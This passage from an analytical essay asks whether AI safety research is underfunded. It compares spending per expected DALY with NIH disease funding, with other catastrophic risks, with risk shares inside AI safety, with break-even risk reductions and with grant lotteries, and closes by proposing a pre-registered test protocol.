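| Method | Do the data exist? | Does it work for a harm that has not happened? | Could it count against the claim? |
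|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one disease | Yes, for public spending | Yes, once someone assumes a probability | Yes, if the probability is low enough |
| Regression across catastrophic risks | Only four usable points | Yes, with the same forecast for every risk | Not reliably |
| Division of money within AI safety | Only after someone sorts the grants | Yes, and the total risk cancels out | For one category, not for the whole field |
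| Change over time | Budgets yes, risk estimates barely | Yes | Only against the claim that funders ignore the danger |
| Break-even reduction | Costs yes, effectiveness no | Yes | Only if someone estimates effectiveness first |
| Grants awarded by lottery | Not yet | Only for what the research produces | Yes, for the kind of research tested |

The comparison with a disease is the most usable today, and the regression is the least.

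### A disease of the same size

A 1% chance of extinction within ten years works out at 13.4 million expected DALYs a year in the United States. In the data that Ballreich and colleagues used, cardiovascular disease caused 12.3 million DALYs in 2019, and the NIH spent $2.4 billion on it, or $195 per DALY. At the same rate, AI would get:

$195 × 13.4 million DALYs = $2.6 billion a year

The US government spends far less than that. Its centre for testing AI models, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress write that the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received $55 million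 for AI research and measurement, including the centre's $10 million.

These sums come to $0.75 and $4.10 per expected DALY, or 260 and 48 times less than the rate for cardiovascular disease. A full count would add safety grants from other agencies, such as the National Science Foundation, but those grants would have to total about $2.5 billion to close the gap.

A low enough estimate of the risk would reverse this result. The $10 million would match the cardiovascular rate if the chance of extinction within ten years were about 1 in 26,000, and the $55 million would match it at about 1 in 4,700. If the estimate is below 1 in 26,000, the government already spends more per expected DALY on AI than on heart disease.

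The choice of disease matters almost as much as the probability. The table applies other NIH rates from 2019 to the same 1% risk.

| Disease | NIH funding per DALY | Matching budget for AI |
|---|---|---|
| COPD | $22 | $0.3 billion |
| Lung cancer | $100 | $1.3 billion |
| Cardiovascular disease | $195 | $2.6 billion |
| Alzheimer's and other dementias | $1,180 | $16 billion |
| HIV/AIDS | $7,310 | $98 billion |

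Cardiovascular disease is a sensible choice because its burden is about the right size, but that doesn't make $2.4 billion the right amount to spend on it. It causes 11% of American DALYs and gets 6% of the NIH's money, so someone who thinks funding should be proportional to burden would call it underfunded too.

Private money complicates the comparison further. Dividing the $1.5–4.5 billion that all sources spend on AI safety research by 13.4 million DALYs gives $110–340 per DALY, which would put AI roughly level with cardiovascular disease at $195. But the cardiovascular figure leaves out spending by drug companies and heart charities, and the AI total includes money from outside the United States. Comparing only public spending is fairer, though it ignores the possibility that governments spend little on AI safety because companies and donors already pay for it.

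If the assumed 1% is right, AI is among the largest causes of lost health in the country, and public research spending on it is tiny compared with spending on other causes of that size. The match in burden is not evidence for the 1%, nor does it show that another dollar of AI safety research would do as much good as another dollar of heart research.

### Other catastrophes as data points

A regression needs more than one data point, so it would have to compare AI with other threats. The 2022 forecasting tournament used the same definition of catastrophe for several of them: the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The table lists the superforecasters' median estimates beside the best available spending figures.

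| Threat | Chance by 2100 | Spending a year | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | $30 million to $10 billion | From philanthropy alone to a guess that includes governments |
| AI | 2.1% | $1.5–4.5 billion | Safety research worldwide |
| Pandemics | 1.8% | $23 billion | US government biosecurity of all kinds |
| Asteroids and other natural hazards, except disease | 0.05% | $340 million | NASA's asteroid defence |
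| Climate change | No comparable forecast | At least $170 billion | US spending on prevention |

Hardly any of these spending figures measure research alone. The pandemic figure comes from a comment on *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* and includes spending by the Defense Department. The commenter was correcting the post, which had apparently treated a request for $88.2 billion over five years as an annual budget. The correction lowered the US share of global government spending on biosecurity from about 90% to about 25%.

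The nuclear range is even less satisfactory. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* suggests that philanthropists give perhaps $30 million a year to nuclear security. 80,000 Hours has guessed $1–10 billion for all sources, but that includes many kinds of government spending, and it is unclear how much of this spending lowers the chance of war. Funding for diplomacy might be a better guide to neglect than the total. The charity Founders Pledge says that donors give only $1–4 million a year to unofficial talks between rival powers that involve the United States.

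Asteroid spending is well documented, but most of it goes to one telescope. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304 million for asteroid defence, including $266 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous objects. Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, which brings the total to about $340 million if the rest of the request went through. For 2027, AGU (2026) reports that a committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope. NASA plans to cut the whole programme to $81 million in 2028. A regression using 2028 figures would show asteroid spending at about a quarter of its present level, even though the number of asteroids would not have changed.

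Four threats have both a forecast and a spending figure. A fair way to test AI is to fit a logarithmic line to the other three and see what it predicts for a threat with a 2.1% chance:

Nuclear spending of $30 million: predicted AI spending of $600 million  
Nuclear spending of $10 billion: predicted AI spending of $11 billion

AI safety's $1.5–4.5 billion is well above the first prediction and well below the second, so whether it looks overfunded or underfunded depends on what counts as spending against nuclear war.

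The probabilities are just as uncertain. For an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 0.8%, while Shulman and Thornley get 7.6% by multiplying Metaculus forecasts. They also quote two figures from Ord for nuclear war over the next century, a 5% chance of a full-scale war and a 0.1% chance of one that destroys humanity's potential. Both could be right, but a regression can use only one of them. Within the tournament, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%.

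Even perfect data would not help much, because with only four data points a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Adding volcanoes, solar storms and a forecast for climate change would make seven, compared with 29 to 46 in most of the NIH studies.

### How the money is divided within AI safety

Comparing kinds of AI risk with one another avoids the hardest problem, estimating the total risk, because only each kind's share of the total matters. If loss of control accounts for half the risk, it still accounts for half when the estimate of the total falls by a factor of ten. People who disagree about whether AI is likely to kill anyone could, in principle, agree on how to divide funding among those risks.

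Researchers running these tests would first need to agree on how much of the risk comes from each cause. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates that if AI as capable as people arrives by 2070, it brings a 5.7% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 6.0% chance by other routes, such as people using obedient AI systems to design a pandemic or keep a dictatorship in power. The paper concludes that Open Philanthropy should broaden its grants beyond loss of control.

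Language models give a very different answer. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 of them for the most likely cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. On average, 88% of a model's answers named loss of control, 10% named competition between developers or countries, and almost none named misuse. Kauk warns that the answers probably echo what people have written. The percentages also measure how often a cause is named as the most likely, which isn't the same as its share of the risk. For example, if every model attributed 51% of the risk to loss of control, all of the answers would name it.

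Suppose that 70% of safety money goes to loss of control and 30% to everything else. This split is invented because a researcher would have to sort thousands of grants to find the real one. The table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when the shares of money match the shares of risk.

| Source of the risk shares | Loss of control | Other routes | D | Which looks underfunded |
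|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest entry, existential catastrophes | 49% | 51% | 0.10 | Other routes |
| Contest entry, all catastrophes | 35% | 65% | 0.26 | Other routes |
| Language models' answers | 88% | 12% | 0.09 | Loss of control |

The first and last rows have nearly the same divergence but opposite implications, so a researcher should always report the shares along with D. D also becomes uninformative when the categories are too fine. If a category with 1% of the risk gets no money, D is infinite, however well the rest is divided.

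*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of estimates. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 experts judged how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause catastrophic harm between late 2025 and late 2030. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics.

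Adding up the 24 probabilities and using each one's share of the total would count many catastrophes more than once, under different names. Eighteen of the probabilities are at least 10%, so the total is above 180%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers could be a cause of both.

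Their definition of catastrophe also mixes harms of very different sizes. Both a million deaths and a financial loss of $100 billion qualify. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would equal a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the financial loss. A risk that mostly threatens markets could therefore get the same score as one that threatens millions of lives. The data are public. A follow-up could ask the experts to divide 100 points among causes that do not overlap, once for deaths and once for money.

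It is also hard to attribute funding to a single risk. A commenter on the contest entry replied that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants already covered the use of AI to make pathogens. If so, some of the money for preventing AI misuse is in biosecurity budgets, and counting only AI safety grants would make misuse look more neglected than it is.

### Whether money follows the danger

Researchers can test whether AI safety budgets change along with risk estimates. This test doesn't require a DALY figure, and a funder that spends too much or too little overall can still pass it by adjusting its budget in response to new information about risk.

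Coefficient Giving, a private funder, increased its commitments to AI safety, security and building up the field from $168 million in 2024 to over $1 billion in 2026. The American government's testing centre has the same $10 million it had in 2024, although AI models have become far more capable since then. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. If the bill passed, Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual budgets.

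It is much harder to say how the risk changed over the same period. The median AI researcher's estimate stayed at 5% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, although ChatGPT was released in between. That flat estimate does not explain why philanthropists increased their spending several times over. Donors were probably reacting to things the median does not capture, such as an earlier expected date for powerful AI, or to growth in their own fortunes.

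Language models could quickly supply estimates to fill the gaps in the series, but these would partly repeat the surveys they were meant to supplement. Kauk put the researchers' question to all 241 models within a single day, and suggests repeating the exercise as new models appear. Newer models gave no higher estimates than older ones, however, and 18% of the explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

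Model releases have exact dates, so they are easier to use than risk estimates. A researcher could compare a funder's AI safety grants in the year after each major release with the trend before it, and use the same funder's grants to other causes as a control. If grants to AI safety and malaria rose equally after a release, the funder had probably become richer. ChatGPT is the most obvious release to study, but it is a poor choice because it appeared in November 2022, the same month that FTX went bankrupt and its Future Fund stopped paying grants. Later releases came so close together that the year after one includes several others.

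A clear response would refute the complaint that funders ignore the danger, but the budget could still be far too small or too large. A lack of response would be stronger evidence about governments than about donors, because donors may have expected the new model and raised spending in advance.

### What another billion dollars has to achieve

A direct test of whether AI safety research is underfunded in the economists' sense is to calculate the break-even reduction, the smallest cut in risk that justifies a given sum. If the US government values a life at $10 million and counts its 335 million residents, an extra $1 billion is justified when it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 3.35 million. A donor who counts all 8.2 billion people, and who could instead save a life for $5,000 through a malaria charity, would need a reduction of at least 1 in 41,000 for the same sum.

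Health economists would use a third standard, a price per year of healthy life. American researchers often cite $50,000, a figure from the mid-1990s that Shulman and Thornley consider arbitrary and outdated. They calculate that inflation and economic growth alone would raise it above $100,000. At $100,000 a year and 40 years per person, a life is worth $4 million, and the required reduction in risk for Americans is 1 in 1.34 million.

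The next table turns the first two standards into the share of the whole risk that $1 billion of research would have to remove.

| Chance of extinction | US government | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1/335,000 | 1/4,100 |
| 1% | 1/33,500 | 1/410 |
| 0.1% | 1/3,350 | 1/41 |
| 0.01% | 1/335 | 1/4 |

Suppose one official puts the risk at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. Both should spend $1 billion on research if they think it would remove a thousandth of the risk, and neither should if they think it would remove none. Their hundredfold disagreement about the danger doesn't affect the decision, so they need to argue about whether the research works. The probability still matters for donors. If two donors both think the research would remove a thousandth of the risk, the one who puts the risk at 10% should give to AI safety and the one who puts it at 0.1% should give to the malaria charity.

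The government's threshold is so low that a research programme can pass it on almost any hopeful assumption. Suppose a programme has a 1% chance of succeeding, and success would remove a hundredth of the risk. On average, the programme would remove 1/10,000 of the risk. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the government would value that reduction at more than three times the programme's cost. But nobody has evidence that the chance of success is 1% rather than 0.01%, and at 0.01% the programme would miss the threshold.

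Suppose the same programme also has a 1% chance of speeding up dangerous capabilities enough to add a hundredth to the risk. Its average effect is then zero, so it fails the test whatever the probability of extinction. With thresholds this small, a modest chance of harm can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Nearly any project against AI risk, asteroids or pandemics will pass a test that ignores this chance, so such a test can't help a government choose between them.

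Evidence about effectiveness is scarce, but some exists and more would be cheap to collect. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues also gave estimates for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% under business as usual to 10% or less, which implies that they expect practical measures to reduce that risk by about two fifths or more. These estimates concern a package of measures rather than research, so it would help to ask the same experts what a named research programme would add.

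A funder could also deliberately create chance differences in funding like those Azoulay and colleagues found in NIH grants. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 alignment projects and funded 60. In its next round, it could use a lottery to fund half of the remaining shortlisted projects. Outside reviewers could then compare what the winners and losers produced over three years, without knowing which projects had won. If the losers did equally good work with money from other funders, or if neither group produced anything useful, that would be evidence against the claim that the field needs more grants of this kind. With about 20 projects in each group, the test could detect only a large difference, so several funders would have to pool their rounds. Reviewers would still be assessing the research itself rather than how many lives it saved.

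### A protocol that could find adequate funding

Each of these tests leaves the analyst with choices that can reverse the answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the available estimates differ. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60%. AI researchers had given 5% in response to nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend, and its version of the question added a condition about "unimpeded" development. An analyst who chose a source after seeing the budgets could make the expected burden about ten times larger by using the audience's estimate instead of the researchers'.

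The remedy is to write down the choices first. In the example below, the analysts use the disease benchmark to test whether the US government spends enough on AI safety research.

| Decision | Commitment made in advance |
|---|---|
| Whose money | The US government's, in the latest full year |
| Which research | All work meant to reduce harm from AI, and half the cost of mixed-purpose research |
| Whose burden | US residents, 40 years lost per death, no discounting |
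| Probabilities | The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for 2100, reported separately |
| Severity | Two cases, with 10% and 68% of people killed |
| Benchmark | $195 per DALY, the NIH's rate for cardiovascular disease |
| Adequately funded | At least half the benchmark rate |
| Underfunded | Less than a tenth of the benchmark rate |
| Inconclusive | Anything in between |

At the full benchmark rate, the government would spend these amounts each year:

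| Forecast | If 10% die | If 68% die |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.1% by 2100 | $71 million | $480 million |
| AI experts, 12% by 2100 | $410 million | $2.8 billion |

In the lowest case, the $55 million that NIST received for AI research and measurement would count as adequate, while the result for the testing centre's $10 million would be inconclusive. In the highest case, both would count as underfunding. The two sides therefore have to agree on the definition of safety research and the severity of the catastrophe before anyone adds up the grants. Otherwise, each could choose the definition and severity that favour its position.

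Critics and advocates of more funding should write the protocol together, and people who do not know the thresholds should classify the grants. Both sides should also say which results would change their minds. An advocate who would call the field underfunded whatever the result needs a different argument, such as the economists', and should then commit to an estimate of what the research achieves. A critic who rejects every probability has a similar problem, because no budget could then count as too small.

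The analysts should publish the result whatever it is and repeat the test on a fixed date. If Congress gives the testing centre $100 million a year, as the draft bill proposes, that funding alone will pass the test in the lowest case. The result will be inconclusive with the superforecasters' probability and the higher death toll, or with the experts' probability and the lower one. The funding will still be below a tenth of the benchmark if the experts' probability is right and the catastrophe kills 68% of people.
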